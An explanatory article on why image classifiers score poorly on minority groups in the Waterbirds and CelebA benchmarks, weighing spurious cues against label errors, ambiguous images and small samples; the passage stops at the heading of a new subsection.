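# Why image classifiers fail on minority groups: label errors, hard images, small samples and spurious cues

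## The two benchmarks and the usual explanation of the gap

An image classifier assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "waterbird" or "landbird". Developers train it on thousands of pictures with known labels and report the share of new pictures it gets right. A classifier that is right on 97% of pictures overall may be right on only 60% of an uncommon kind. Much of the research on such gaps uses two image collections, Waterbirds and CelebA. The uncommon pictures in Waterbirds show waterbirds on land, and those in CelebA show men with blond hair.

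Most researchers explain the gap by saying that the classifier has learned to judge birds by the scenery or hair colour by gender. But it might also do badly on rare kinds of picture because of wrong labels, blurred photographs or too few examples. Telling these causes apart requires some vocabulary and a close look at how the two datasets were made.

A *group* is the set of images that share a class label and a value of a second attribute, for example "waterbird, land background". Two classes and two backgrounds make four groups. A *minority group* is one that is rare in the training data. A *spurious cue* is an attribute, such as the background, that correlates with the label in training but does not define it. *Cue reliance* means the model's prediction changes when the spurious cue changes but the labelled object stays the same.

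*Ordinary training*, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the model with the smallest average loss over all n training images, (1/n) Σ loss(image, label). The loss is a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from the label. The formula doesn't take groups into account, so a group with 1% of the images gets about 1% of the weight in the average. *Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst.

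### How the two datasets came about

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds so that they could control the cue. They started from CUB, a collection of bird photographs with species labels and a pixel-accurate outline of each bird. They labelled a bird "waterbird" if its species was a seabird (albatross, cormorant, gull, pelican, tern and others) or waterfowl (mallard, grebe, merganser and others), and "landbird" otherwise. Their species list contains errors, and each one mislabels every photograph of the species concerned.

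They then cut out each bird and pasted it onto a scene from Places, a collection of landscape photographs. The water scenes showed an ocean or a natural lake, and the land scenes showed a bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, they placed 95% of waterbirds on water and 95% of landbirds on land. In the validation and test sets, they split each class evenly between the two backgrounds so that there would be enough images of the rare combinations to measure. Developers use the validation set to choose settings such as when to stop training.

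CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs with yes-or-no annotations for many facial attributes. Sagawa and colleagues used "blond hair" as the label and "male" as the spurious cue, and kept the official split into training, validation and test images. The images are not composites and the groups were not balanced, so blond men are scarce in the test set, as they are in the whole collection. The counts below come from *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026), a paper on generating extra training images.

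| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Waterbirds** | **4,795** | **1,199** | **5,794** |
| Landbird, land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbird, water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird, land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbird, water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| **CelebA** | **162,770** | **19,867** | **19,962** |
| Not blond, woman | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| Not blond, man | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
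| Blond, woman | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
| Blond, man | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |

Background alone predicts the label well in Waterbirds, but gender in CelebA only changes the odds that someone is blond. In Waterbirds, a rule that ignored the bird and answered "waterbird" whenever the image showed water would be right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95%. In CelebA, only 24% of the women in the training set are blond, so a rule that used only gender would do best to answer "not blond" for everyone, which is right 85% of the time.

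The Waterbirds test set has different group proportions from the training set, so Sagawa and colleagues computed accuracy for each group and averaged the results using the training proportions as weights. Waterbirds on land have a weight of only 1.2%, so raising their accuracy from 60% to 100% would raise the reported average by less than half a percentage point.

### The gap, in 2019 and since

Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, until it fitted nearly every training image, including those in the smallest groups. On Waterbirds, its test accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. On CelebA, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%.

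They compared ordinary training with *Group DRO* (distributionally robust optimisation), which minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. It does this by raising the weight of images from high-loss groups as training proceeds. At first, worst-group accuracy rose to 76.9% on Waterbirds but stayed at 41.1% on CelebA. The gains were limited because a network that fits every training image has almost no loss in any group, which leaves no worst group to favour. Group DRO worked once they kept the network from fitting every image, either by penalising large parameters or by stopping training early. They also tried *reweighting*, in which images from small groups count for more by a fixed amount. With tuned settings, it reached 88.0% on the worst Waterbirds group and 83.3% on the worst CelebA group, somewhat below Group DRO.

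The next table compares their tuned results with scores published since. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) extends Group DRO to shifts within a group. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) describes training on birds moved to new backgrounds. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) presents a tree-shaped network that sorts images into easy and hard branches. Each cell gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in percent.

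| Source | Waterbirds, ordinary training | Waterbirds, Group DRO | CelebA, ordinary training | CelebA, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | 97.0 / 63.7 | 93.5 / 91.4 | 94.9 / 47.8 | 92.9 / 88.9 |
| Jo and colleagues (2025) | 97.3 / 62.6 | 92.7 / 90.6 | 94.9 / 47.7 | 92.6 / 89.3 |
| Roder and Schweighofer | 93.6 / 74.9 | 94.8 / 82.2 | – | – |
| Luo and colleagues | 90.8 / 73.2 | 92.0 / 89.9 | 95.5 / 44.6 | 93.9 / 88.9 |
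| Garg and colleagues | 97.3 / 63.3 | 92.7 / 90.7 | 95.7 / 40.3 | 92.8 / 89.3 |

The agreement between rows is weaker evidence than it looks because the table holds fewer separate experiments than rows. Garg and colleagues copied these baselines from earlier papers, and Luo and colleagues did the same for Group DRO. Roder and Schweighofer ran both methods again and found a much smaller advantage for Group DRO. This may be partly because they used overall validation accuracy to decide when to stop training, while Sagawa and colleagues used the worst group's validation accuracy. Roder and Schweighofer's averages also count every test image equally, so they are not comparable with the weighted averages.

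Newer networks have the gap too. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports that a version of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, reached 87.5% average accuracy on Waterbirds and 73.9% on the worst group after further training on the benchmark.

### The usual inference, at its strongest

Researchers usually infer from a model's poor performance on the minority group that it relies on the spurious cue. *Spuriousness-Aware Meta-Learning for Learning Robust Classifiers* (2024) uses the difference between average and worst-group accuracy to measure reliance on spurious correlations. *Penalty-Based First-Order Methods for Bilevel Optimization with Minimax and Constrained Lower-Level Problems* (2026) attributes the failure on blond men to models that use gender as a proxy for hair colour. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning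 under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, start from the same kind of explanation for Waterbirds, although they study the effects of wrong labels.

There is a good argument for this explanation, and the best version comes from Waterbirds, whose designers chose the backgrounds. If they did so without regard to the individual bird, the waterbirds on land should be about as sharp, as typical and as correctly labelled as the waterbirds on water. But if waterbirds on land were the worst group at 60.0%, a weighted average of 97.3% is possible only if waterbirds on water scored at least 89%. The two groups, each with 642 test images, would then be about 30 points apart despite differing only in background, so the background must contribute to the gap.

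Even this reasoning has a gap, because a forest might hide a bird's outline better than open water does. The argument is much weaker for CelebA, where nobody chose which hair color went with which gender. Blond men may differ from blond women in hair length, in lighting or in how annotators used the word "blond", and any of these differences could lower the classifier's score on them.

Several further observations would support the inference, and researchers have made some of them.

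If the cue is easier to learn than the object, a briefly trained model should behave like the background rule, which would score 95% on the weighted average and 0% on both minority groups. After one pass through the Waterbirds training images, the ordinary model of Sagawa and colleagues scored 93.8% and 6.7%. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) use this pattern by first training a restricted model and then giving extra weight to the images it misclassifies.

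If the usual explanation is right, the gap should widen as the cue becomes more reliable. *Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling* (2023) reports worst-group accuracy for ordinary training on versions of Waterbirds with different shares of matched backgrounds. It was 84.4% with 70% matched, 71.3% with 95%, 48.7% with 99% and 30.3% with 100%. This is good evidence, but minority examples also get scarcer as the cue gets stronger. If the number of waterbirds stays the same, raising the matched share from 70% to 99% cuts the waterbirds on land from roughly 330 to 11.

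Roder and Schweighofer trained only on the two majority groups, so no training image contradicted the background cue. Accuracy with ordinary training fell to 33.4% on the worst group and 68.4% overall. A classifier that used only the background would have scored 0% and 50% on that test set. The model therefore relied heavily on the background but still made some use of the bird.

Garg and colleagues drew heat maps of the image regions that influenced their network. The maps highlighted the water in the branch for easy waterbirds, and the eyes, cheeks and mouth in the branch for easy blond faces. The paper shows five images per branch, from a network of unusual design, so this is more an illustration than a measurement.

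If down-weighting the majority groups raises the worst group's accuracy, the spurious cue was probably the cause of the gap. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, based a statistic, K, on this idea. K is the logarithm of how much more probable the worst group's true labels are under a reweighted model than under an ordinary one. It was 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++, a set of photographs of 60 kinds of object in varying contexts. Yet ordinary training left nearly as much spread between groups on NICO++ as on Waterbirds (standard deviations of 11.1 and 12.7 points), so large gaps can exist where the spurious correlation is not the main difficulty. A high K is not conclusive evidence that the cue is the cause, because weighting groups equally also evens out the classes.

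The most direct evidence would come from a paired swap, which shows the classifier the same object with two values of the cue and counts how many predictions change. Worst-group accuracy does not include this comparison.

The usual explanation does not easily account for one result. Roder and Schweighofer tested models that had never trained on Waterbirds and so could not have learned its 95% pattern from it. CLIP scored 31.5% on its worst group. Qwen3-VL, a model that handles images and text, scored 70.6%, even though the prompt told it to ignore the background. These models may have learned the same association elsewhere, since real waterbirds do live near water. Or some of the images, or their labels, may be a problem for any model.

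### Four rival causes

The first rival explanation is *label error*, where a label is wrong under the dataset's own definition, so a correct prediction counts as a mistake. *Annotation ambiguity* means that careful annotators disagree because the class has no sharp boundary, as with hair between blond and brown, so no model can match every recorded label. *Intrinsic difficulty* is how hard an image is to classify from the labelled object alone, as when a bird is tiny or blurred. There may also be *too few images*, either to learn from (56 waterbirds on land) or to measure accuracy with (180 blond men).

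Each of these can explain the gap instead of cue reliance if it would lower the score even of a model that ignored the cue. Some can also cause cue reliance, by leaving the model with so little other evidence that its prediction depends on the cue.

A calculation from the group counts makes the difference concrete. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, split a classifier's judgement into three factors: evidence from the object, evidence from the attribute and the balance of the classes. Suppose a model has learned the training proportions exactly, and suppose that object and attribute are independent within each class. Then the odds it gives to "waterbird" are

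odds = (evidence from the bird) × (evidence from the background) × (class balance).

A land background multiplies the odds of "waterbird" by about 1/19, and the scarcity of waterbirds multiplies them by about 1/3.3, for a combined factor of 1/62. The model therefore classifies a waterbird on land correctly only if the evidence from the bird itself favours "waterbird" by more than 62 to 1. For a blond man in CelebA, the evidence for "blond" must exceed 48 to 1, the product of 8.4 for gender and 5.7 for the overall scarcity of blond hair. A model that ignored gender would still need evidence of more than 5.7 to 1 to label anyone blond, so part of what looks like gender bias in the score for blond men comes from the overall scarcity of blond hair.

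A sharp photograph of a tern might offer evidence of 1,000 to 1 for "waterbird". On land the odds come out at 16 to 1, and the model is right. A blurred tern might offer only 20 to 1. On water the model still gets it right, at 115 to 1, but on land the odds fall to about 1 to 3 and it answers "landbird". It makes this error because it relies on the background and the blur leaves too little evidence from the bird to outweigh it. By contrast, a model that clearly recognises a landbird wrongly labelled "waterbird" will be marked wrong on either background. If the model stopped using the background, the odds for the blurred tern on land would rise to 6 to 1 and it would answer correctly, but the mislabelled landbird would still count as a mistake.

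## Wrong and ambiguous labels in Waterbirds

Waterbirds contains landbirds labeled "waterbird", pictures with a second bird in the background, and scenes that people would struggle to classify as land or water. Most of these problems arose when Sagawa and colleagues combined birds from CUB with scenes from Places.

### Two faults and a corrected dataset

*MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) reports two faults found while testing a new training method. The method covers the parts of each image that most influenced a trained network, then trains the network for one more pass so that it has to use other parts.

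Some of the Places photographs already contained birds. When Sagawa and colleagues pasted a CUB bird onto one of these, the resulting image had more than one bird but only one label. A picture labelled "landbird" might show a sparrow in front of a lake with ducks on it, so "waterbird" would also be a fair answer. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues removed such pictures by hand. They also corrected the labels of landbirds that had been labelled as waterbirds because of similar species names.

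On the corrected data, their ResNet-50 reached a worst-group accuracy of 80.8% (±1.3) with ordinary training and 89.3% (±3.1) with Group DRO. They compared the 80.8% with the 60% that Sagawa and colleagues had published, and attributed the increase to fixing the two faults. If that is right, bad labels and stray birds would account for about half of the classifier's errors on its worst group.

The comparison can't support so strong a conclusion, because more than the labels changed. The 60% came from a different team's training run of 300 passes through the data, and training settings strongly affect results on this benchmark. Sagawa and colleagues used a strong penalty on large parameters and got only 21.3% on the same uncorrected images. The test images changed too. If classifiers often got the pictures with two birds wrong, removing those pictures would raise a model's score even if it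 had learned nothing new.

The scores other teams have achieved with ordinary training on the original data are a better comparison. The highest score in the table comes from *ExMap* (Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer, 2024), a paper on finding groups without group labels.

| Run | Data | Ordinary training, worst group | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues, 300 passes | original | 60.0 | 76.9 |
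| Sagawa and colleagues, tuned | original | 63.7 | 91.4 |
| Roder and Schweighofer | original | 74.9 | 82.2 |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | original | 76.8 | – |
| Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues | corrected | 80.8 | 89.3 |

The advantage of the corrected data shrinks from 21 points to 6 when measured against Roder and Schweighofer's 74.9%. Their five runs had a spread of 3.3 points, so even the 6 points are uncertain. Using the 76.8% would cut the advantage to 4 points, but that figure is less reliable. Chakraborty and colleagues write that they trained the ordinary model themselves, yet their corresponding CelebA score, 41.1%, is the same as Sagawa and colleagues' to one decimal place. They also took some other baselines from the MaskTune paper, so their comparisons may mix scores on corrected images with scores on the original ones.

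Group DRO does not show a large gain from the correction. It reaches 89.3% on the corrected data, slightly below the 91.4% that Sagawa and colleagues reached on the original. Its lead over ordinary training is 8.5 points on the corrected data, compared with 7.3 points in Roder and Schweighofer's runs on the original. This suggests that the problem Group DRO remedies, whatever it is, remained after the labels were corrected.

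To isolate the effect of the labels, someone would have to train the same network with the same settings on the original and the corrected labels, then score both models on the same corrected test set. Without that experiment, the best available check is arithmetic based on an estimate of how many labels are wrong.

### Where the species error probably came from

The main text of the MaskTune paper does not name the mislabelled species, but the image counts give a good clue. The rule that Sagawa and colleagues published for labelling waterbirds covers 43 of CUB's 200 species, including gulls, terns, auklets and grebes. CUB has 5,994 training images, six short of 30 for every species. Sagawa and colleagues split these images into training and validation sets, which together contain 1,379 waterbirds. If no species has more than 30 training images, 45 species would have at most 1,350 and 47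 would have at least 1,404, so the waterbirds must come from 46 species, three more than the rule covers.

A program that searched species names for the letters "tern" would wrongly add exactly three species to the waterbirds, because "Eastern" and "Western" contain those letters. These are Eastern Towhee, Western Meadowlark and Western Wood Pewee, which live in scrub, grassland and woodland. The search would also match Western Grebe and Western Gull, but the rule already counts them as waterbirds. It would have to ignore capital letters to find both the terns and the extra species, since CUB's folders have names like "142.Black_Tern" and "021.Eastern_Towhee", according to a file list from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory.

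Mistaking the two waterthrushes, which are small songbirds, for waterbirds would not explain the 1,379 images. It would add only two species, and the resulting 45 are too few to produce that many images.

A dataset in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers some independent support. The dataset, modelled on Waterbirds, uses CUB photographs to test whether corrections to a model's knowledge hold up when the background changes. It assigns each species a habitat, "land" or "water". Eastern Towhee, Western Meadowlark and Western Wood Pewee are listed under "water", and Green-tailed Towhee under "land". Someone who knew birds would probably not separate the two towhees, but a search for "tern" would, because it matches "Eastern" and "Western". Wang and colleagues may have reused the older labels, in which case their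 list shows what those labels were.

The same dataset shows how selecting images by a model's mistakes can amplify such an error. Wang and colleagues kept 500 images on which their model's answer disagreed with the labelled habitat, and then taught the model the labelled habitat. CUB has about 180 photographs of the three species. A model that correctly answered "land" for a meadowlark would be marked wrong, so the selection would favour these photographs and the edit would teach the model a false answer.

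The "tern" explanation is still an inference from names and counts, but it would be easy to check. Sagawa and colleagues released the script that generated the dataset. A copy of Waterbirds on Hugging Face, a site for sharing data and models, also lists each bird's species beside its label. Sagawa and colleagues warn in their release notes that running the script again will not reproduce the exact dataset, because the random choices will differ. But matching names involves no random choice, so a fault there would reappear in every variant of Waterbirds generated with the script.

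### What the error does to test scores

The three species have about 30 test photographs each, so about 90 (7%) of the 1,284 test images labelled "waterbird" would show landbirds. A classifier that recognised every bird correctly and ignored the background would answer "landbird" for those images and be marked wrong each time. It would therefore score 93% on waterbirds and 100% on landbirds.

This perfect classifier would have a worst-group accuracy of 93% and, with the usual weighting by training proportions, an average accuracy of 98.4%. Using the difference between the two to measure cue reliance would give a value of more than 5 points, even though the classifier doesn't rely on the cue.

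But the perfect classifier would score 93% on both backgrounds, because Sagawa and colleagues assigned backgrounds by label and not by species. About 45 of the mislabelled birds should therefore be on land and about 45 on water, out of 642 images in each group.

The general case takes a little algebra. Let e be the share of images in a waterbird group that really show landbirds. Let a be the model's accuracy on the real waterbirds, and b the share of the mislabelled landbirds for which it answers "waterbird" and so gets credit. The group's measured accuracy is

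accuracy = (1 − e) × a + e × b.

With e equal on both backgrounds, the gap between the two waterbird groups is

gap = (1 − e) × (a on water − a on land) + e × (b on water − b on land).

If the model ignores the background, and the birds in the two groups are equally hard to recognise, both differences are zero and so is the gap, whatever the value of e. If the model does rely on the background, the errors have little effect on the gap. Suppose it recognises 95% of real waterbirds on water and 65% on land, and answers "waterbird" for 40% of the mislabelled landbirds on water and for none on land. The true gap is 30 points and the measured gap is 30.7. The species errors can't explain why the model does so much worse on waterbirds on land than on waterbirds on water.

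Mislabelled test images can lower both scores. In Sagawa and colleagues' 60.0% run, the model correctly classified about 385 of the 642 waterbirds on land. In the worst case, where all 45 mislabelled birds were among its mistakes, correcting the test labels would move those birds out of the group and leave about 385 correct out of 597, or 64.5%. Corrected test labels can therefore account for at most 4.5 of the 20.8 points between 60.0% and 80.8%.

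The same calculation for Roder and Schweighofer's model raises its worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to at most 80.5%, close to the 80.8% that Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues measured on their corrected data. The match may be a coincidence, and the calculation assumes that waterbirds on land were the worst group and that the model was marked wrong on every mislabelled bird. But it shows that correcting 45 test labels could bring a well-trained ordinary model to about 80.8%, with no improvement in what the model had learned.

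Removing the pictures with two birds probably can't explain the rest of the difference from 60.0%. Starting from 385 correct out of 597, the team would have had to remove about 120 more pictures, a fifth of the group, all of them ones the model got wrong. The other possible causes are the training set labels and the different training settings. Based on the table above, the settings seem to explain most of the remaining difference.

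Unlike the species error, the problem of two-bird pictures depends on the background. Gulls and ducks are easy to see in photographs of oceans and lakes, while birds in a dense forest are harder to see. If water scenes contain visible birds more often than forest scenes, this fault lowers the score of landbirds on water more than that of landbirds on land. It can therefore create a gap between groups even in a model that doesn't use the water itself as a cue. The loss can't exceed the share of affected pictures, so if 5% of a group's pictures contain a second bird, the group loses at most 5 points.

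A model trained on Waterbirds could score above 93% by repeating the dataset's labeling mistake. The training set has about 72 photographs of the three species, and a network can learn from them that meadowlarks go with the label "waterbird". It would then be marked correct for giving meadowlarks in the test set the same label. The 91.4% that Sagawa and colleagues reached with Group DRO is therefore not necessarily close to the limit.

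Models that never trained on Waterbirds cannot have learned the labelling mistake. In Roder and Schweighofer's tests, correct labels would raise CLIP's score from 31.5% to about 34% and Qwen3-VL's from 70.6% to about 76%, if waterbirds on land were the worst group for both models and every mislabelled bird counted against them. So bad labels can explain only a small part of these failures.

### What the error does in training

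Sagawa and colleagues trained on 80% of CUB's training images, including about 72 of the 90 photographs of the three species. Because these birds were labelled "waterbird", the researchers put 95% of them on water backgrounds. The training set therefore has about 68 landbirds on water labelled "waterbird" and 184 labelled correctly. On land, about 4 landbirds have the wrong label and 3,498 have the right one.

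If a network can tell landbirds from waterbirds but can't tell a meadowlark from other landbirds, the background gives it useful information about the label even when the bird is clearly visible. Of the landbirds pictured on water, 27% are labelled "waterbird", compared with about 0.1% of those pictured on land. Unless the network learns to recognise the three species or memorises individual images, the best way for it to reduce its training loss is to become less confident about landbirds whenever it detects water.

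The odds calculation from the previous section shows how large this effect could be. Assume that a model has learned the training proportions exactly and that the three species look to it like any other landbirds. About 989 of the 1,057 training images in the group "waterbird, water background" show real waterbirds. On a water background, the model answers "landbird" only if

184 × P(appearance | landbird) > 989 × P(appearance | waterbird) + 68 × P(appearance | landbird),

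where P(appearance | landbird) is the probability that a landbird would look like the bird in the picture. Moving the 68 to the left-hand side leaves 116, so the bird's appearance must favour "landbird" by more than 989/116, or about 8.5 to 1. With correct labels, there would be 252 landbirds on water and no 68 on the other side, and the threshold would be 989/252, or 3.9 to 1. A blurred sparrow whose appearance favours "landbird" by 5 to 1 would be classified correctly by a model trained on correct labels, but the errors are enough to make the model answer "waterbird".

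The same calculation for waterbirds on land gives a threshold of about 67 to 1 with or without the errors, because so few of the wrong labels are on land. In this idealised model, the species errors make the network rely more on the water cue, which hurts landbirds on water but hardly affects waterbirds on land, normally the worst group. A real network may not treat the two backgrounds so separately. If it learns to rely more on backgrounds in general, it will also do worse on waterbirds on land.

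Correcting the labels also changes the group sizes, which makes before-and-after comparisons harder to interpret. If Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues changed the labels but not the pictures, the training group of landbirds on water grew from 184 to about 252, less any pictures they removed, and the share of landbirds shown on land fell from 95% to about 93%. Either the larger minority group or the less reliable background cue could raise the worst group's score, apart from any effect of the better labels.

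### Backgrounds that are hard to call land or water

Sagawa and colleagues labelled each background by its Places category, but a photograph of a lake can show mostly wooded shore, and a photograph of a forest can include a stream. Roburin, Corbière and colleagues (2022) noted "water" scenes full of vegetation and "land" scenes full of water in *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness*. Their method sorts training images by texture and colour to recover the groups without labels.

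It is hard to say how common such scenes are, but *Label Efficient Group Robustness* (2024) offers a rough upper limit. It describes a method that infers each image's group, and compares the results with the official labels. On average, 88.6% of the inferred group labels on Waterbirds matched the official ones (precision), and the method recovered 86.4% of each group's images (recall). On a dataset of coloured digits, where the cue is rarely in doubt, both figures were 98.2%. The share of misleading backgrounds in Waterbirds might be as high as about one in ten, but some of the disagreement must come from the method's own mistakes, including mistakes about the birds.

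Unclear backgrounds do not make the bird's label wrong. They put the picture in a group where it does not really belong, and this tends to hide cue reliance. Suppose that a share f of the scenes in each category look like the other category. Let A be a model's accuracy on waterbirds in front of scenes that look like water, and B its accuracy in front of scenes that look like land. The measured gap between the two waterbird groups is

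[(1 − f) × A + f × B] − [(1 − f) × B + f × A] = (1 − 2f) × (A − B).

With f at 10%, a true gap of 37.5 points would show up as a gap of 30.

The effect on the cue is larger in training. At f = 10%, about 106 of the 1,057 waterbirds labeled as on water would appear in front of something that looks like land, as would 50 of the 56 labeled as on land. The training set would then contain about 156 waterbirds on apparent land, nearly three times the official count, and the background would match the class in 86% of training images instead of 95%. So if unclear scenes are common, the benchmark is easier than its group counts suggest, and a model that fails on it does so despite having more counterexamples to learn from.

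### Errors inherited from CUB

Waterbirds also inherits CUB's species labeling errors. The 2015 paper that introduced NABirds, a larger collection of bird photographs, put CUB's error rate at over 4%. *Automated dataset generation for image recognition using the example of taxonomy* (2018) quotes its explanation that paid online workers without expertise were poor at telling similar species apart. *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020) used corrected labels to produce a cleaned version called CUB++, dropping every image whose true species was not among CUB's 200. This removed 119 training images and 133 test images, about 2% of CUB, so around half of the errors involve species that CUB was not meant to include.

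A 4% error rate in species labels matters much less for the two-way choice between waterbird and landbird, because someone who mistakes one gull for another has still labelled a waterbird. If the wrong species labels had been assigned at random, about 3% of the images labelled "waterbird" would show landbirds, since most of CUB's species are landbirds. The true figure is probably far lower, because people confuse birds that look alike.

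Expert checks of ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs, support this. Luccioni and Rolnick (2022), in *Bugs in the Data*, asked ecologists to review its animal pictures, and the ecologists found wrong labels on 7% of the bird images. In the "crane" class, 22% of the images were wrong and showed herons and egrets, which are also shallow-water birds. Mistakes like these would not change a waterbird label, so the three species with "tern" in their names are likely to be a bigger source of wrong labels in Waterbirds than all of CUB's species errors together.

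### Birds near the boundary

Even if every species label were correct, careful annotators would disagree about whether some birds are waterbirds. The published rule relies on the word "seabird", and neither that word nor "waterbird" has a fixed meaning. NOAA Fisheries, the US agency for marine resources, says there is no concrete definition of a seabird and does not count loons and grebes as true seabirds. Sagawa and colleagues avoided that problem by listing loons and grebes as waterfowl. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers uses "waterbirds" much more broadly on its *Waterbirds* page, for 210 species that include wading birds and birds of wetlands and marshes.

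All five kingfisher species in CUB are landbirds under the rule, though most of them catch fish. The Marsh Wren, the Seaside Sparrow and the Northern Waterthrush are also landbirds, though they live in or beside wet places. These labels follow the dataset's definition, so they are not errors, but a person given only the word "waterbird" might well label a kingfisher as one.

Roughly 150 of the 4,510 landbirds in the test set, or about 3%, are kingfishers. A classifier that ignored the background and treated all kingfishers as waterbirds would lose about 3 points of accuracy on landbirds, equally on land and water backgrounds. Models trained on Waterbirds can learn that kingfishers count as landbirds, because the training set contains about 120 kingfishers with that label, but a model such as CLIP, which has only the class names, can't.

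Kingfishers also show how an ambiguous bird can increase the influence of the background. If a kingfisher's appearance favours neither class, a model that uses the background will rely on it entirely. With the training proportions, the odds of "waterbird" are 5.7 to 1 on water and 1 to 62 on land, so the model correctly classifies the kingfisher as a landbird on land but misclassifies it as a waterbird on water. The ambiguity alone would lower accuracy equally in both landbird groups, but a model that uses the background loses accuracy only on landbirds on water.

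## Inconsistent hair-colour labels in CelebA

In Waterbirds, a bird's label follows from its species, so one mistake in the species list mislabels about 60 photographs in the same way. In CelebA, somebody judged whether the hair in each image was blond, and two people often disagree about the same face. The errors are scattered over individual images, so nobody can find them by checking a list.

### How CelebA got its labels

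CelebA contains 202,599 photographs of 10,177 people, each labelled yes or no for 40 attributes such as "eyeglasses" and "pointy nose". The dataset's creators wrote in their 2015 paper introducing it only that a professional labelling company had supplied the labels. Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) point out in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* that the creators neither described the procedure nor estimated its accuracy. It is unclear how many people judged each image, whether they saw the whole photograph or a crop, and what instructions they had for distinguishing blond hair from brown.

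The yes-or-no format also causes problems. Blond, brown, black and grey hair are four separate questions, so a person can be labelled with two hair colours or none. Lingenfelter (2021), in *Face Captioning Using Prominent Feature Recognition*, found that 2.33% of the images with any hair-colour label had more than one, most often brown with black or brown with blond. Annotators also can't answer "can't tell". If a hat covers a man's hair, they still have to choose, and the natural choice is "not blond".

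### What the audits measured

Wu and colleagues asked two people to independently label the same 1,000 randomly chosen images. They also used face-recognition software and a check by eye to find 5,068 pairs of images in CelebA that show the same shot of the same face, sometimes with different brightness or other edits, and compared the labels of the two copies.

Finally, they estimated the error rate of CelebA's labels for only the 12 attributes on which their two annotators had agreed at least 95% of the time. Two people labelled at least 500 images for each original label value and settled their disagreements by discussion. Agreement on blond hair was 89.9%, so they did not estimate its error rate.

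| Attribute | Images on which two annotators disagreed (of 1,000) | Duplicate pairs with different labels (of 5,068) | Wrong "yes" labels | Wrong "no" labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair | 101 | 112 | – | – |
| Brown hair | 284 | 376 | – | – |
| Black hair | 232 | 270 | – | – |
| Grey hair | 37 | 49 | 17.0% | 3.8% |
| Male | 23 | 12 | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Mouth slightly open | 17 | 178 | 1.6% | 20.9% |

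Disagreement on 10% of images is high given that only about 15% of CelebA's images are labelled blond. If each annotator marked 150 of the 1,000 images as blond, they agreed on about 100, and each marked about 50 that the other did not. On that assumption, a second annotator would confirm a "blond" label only about two-thirds of the time.

CelebA's own labels are more consistent than that. If one copy of a duplicated photograph has the label "blond", the other copy lacks it 7% of the time. The labels may be more consistent because the same employee labelled both copies, or because the company had a rule that Wu and colleagues' annotators did not know. The comparison can't detect a mistake that the company made on both copies.

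The only direct check of CelebA's blond labels is in *MAAD-Face* (Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues, 2020), which presents a larger collection of face labels built partly from CelebA's. Human evaluators judged 50 images labelled blond and 50 labelled not blond, and disagreed with three labels of each kind. That is an error rate of 6% for both labels, but three out of 50 is compatible with any true rate from about 1% to 17%. Terhörst and colleagues describe the results as indicators, since they reflect the opinions of three people.

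Blond men make up less than 1% of CelebA, so a random sample of 1,000 images would include about nine of them. Terhörst and colleagues' evaluators saw 50 images labelled blond, of which about three would show men. Samples like these could give a quite accurate overall error rate but almost no information about label errors among blond men, the group on which classifiers do worst.

### What happens when someone fixes an attribute

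Wu and colleagues corrected the labels for one attribute, "mouth slightly open", across the whole dataset. They relabelled about 61,000 images by hand, including the entire test set. They then used classifiers trained on the corrected images to sort the rest, and checked samples of the result. They discarded 166 images as unusable and marked 797 as showing too little of the mouth to judge. The share of images labelled "mouth not open" fell from 51.7% to 36.6%.

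They then trained several networks on the old and the corrected labels. A ResNet-50 trained on the old labels scored 93.95% when tested on the old labels and 85.24% when tested on the corrected ones. A ResNet-50 trained and tested on the corrected labels scored 95.33%.

So the network had learned the company's mistakes along with the attribute, and repeating them raised its score. A high score therefore doesn't mean the labels are good, and human agreement doesn't limit how high a classifier can score. If the company applied a rule consistently, even an odd one, a network can learn it and match the labels better than a careful person who doesn't know the rule.

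Lingenfelter found signs of the same thing in other attributes. He checked random samples of 400 "yes" labels and 400 "no" labels for each of seven attributes that he considered reasonably objective. About a quarter of the "yes" labels for "wearing necklace" were wrong, and 100 of the 102 people mislabelled were women. For "wearing necktie", 14% of the "yes" labels were wrong, and all 56 people mislabelled were men, most of them in a collared shirt and coat. He suspects that the annotators misunderstood a set of reference images. Whatever the cause, a network can learn from these errors that a collared shirt means "necktie", which it could not learn from random errors.

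### Two estimates for the dataset as a whole

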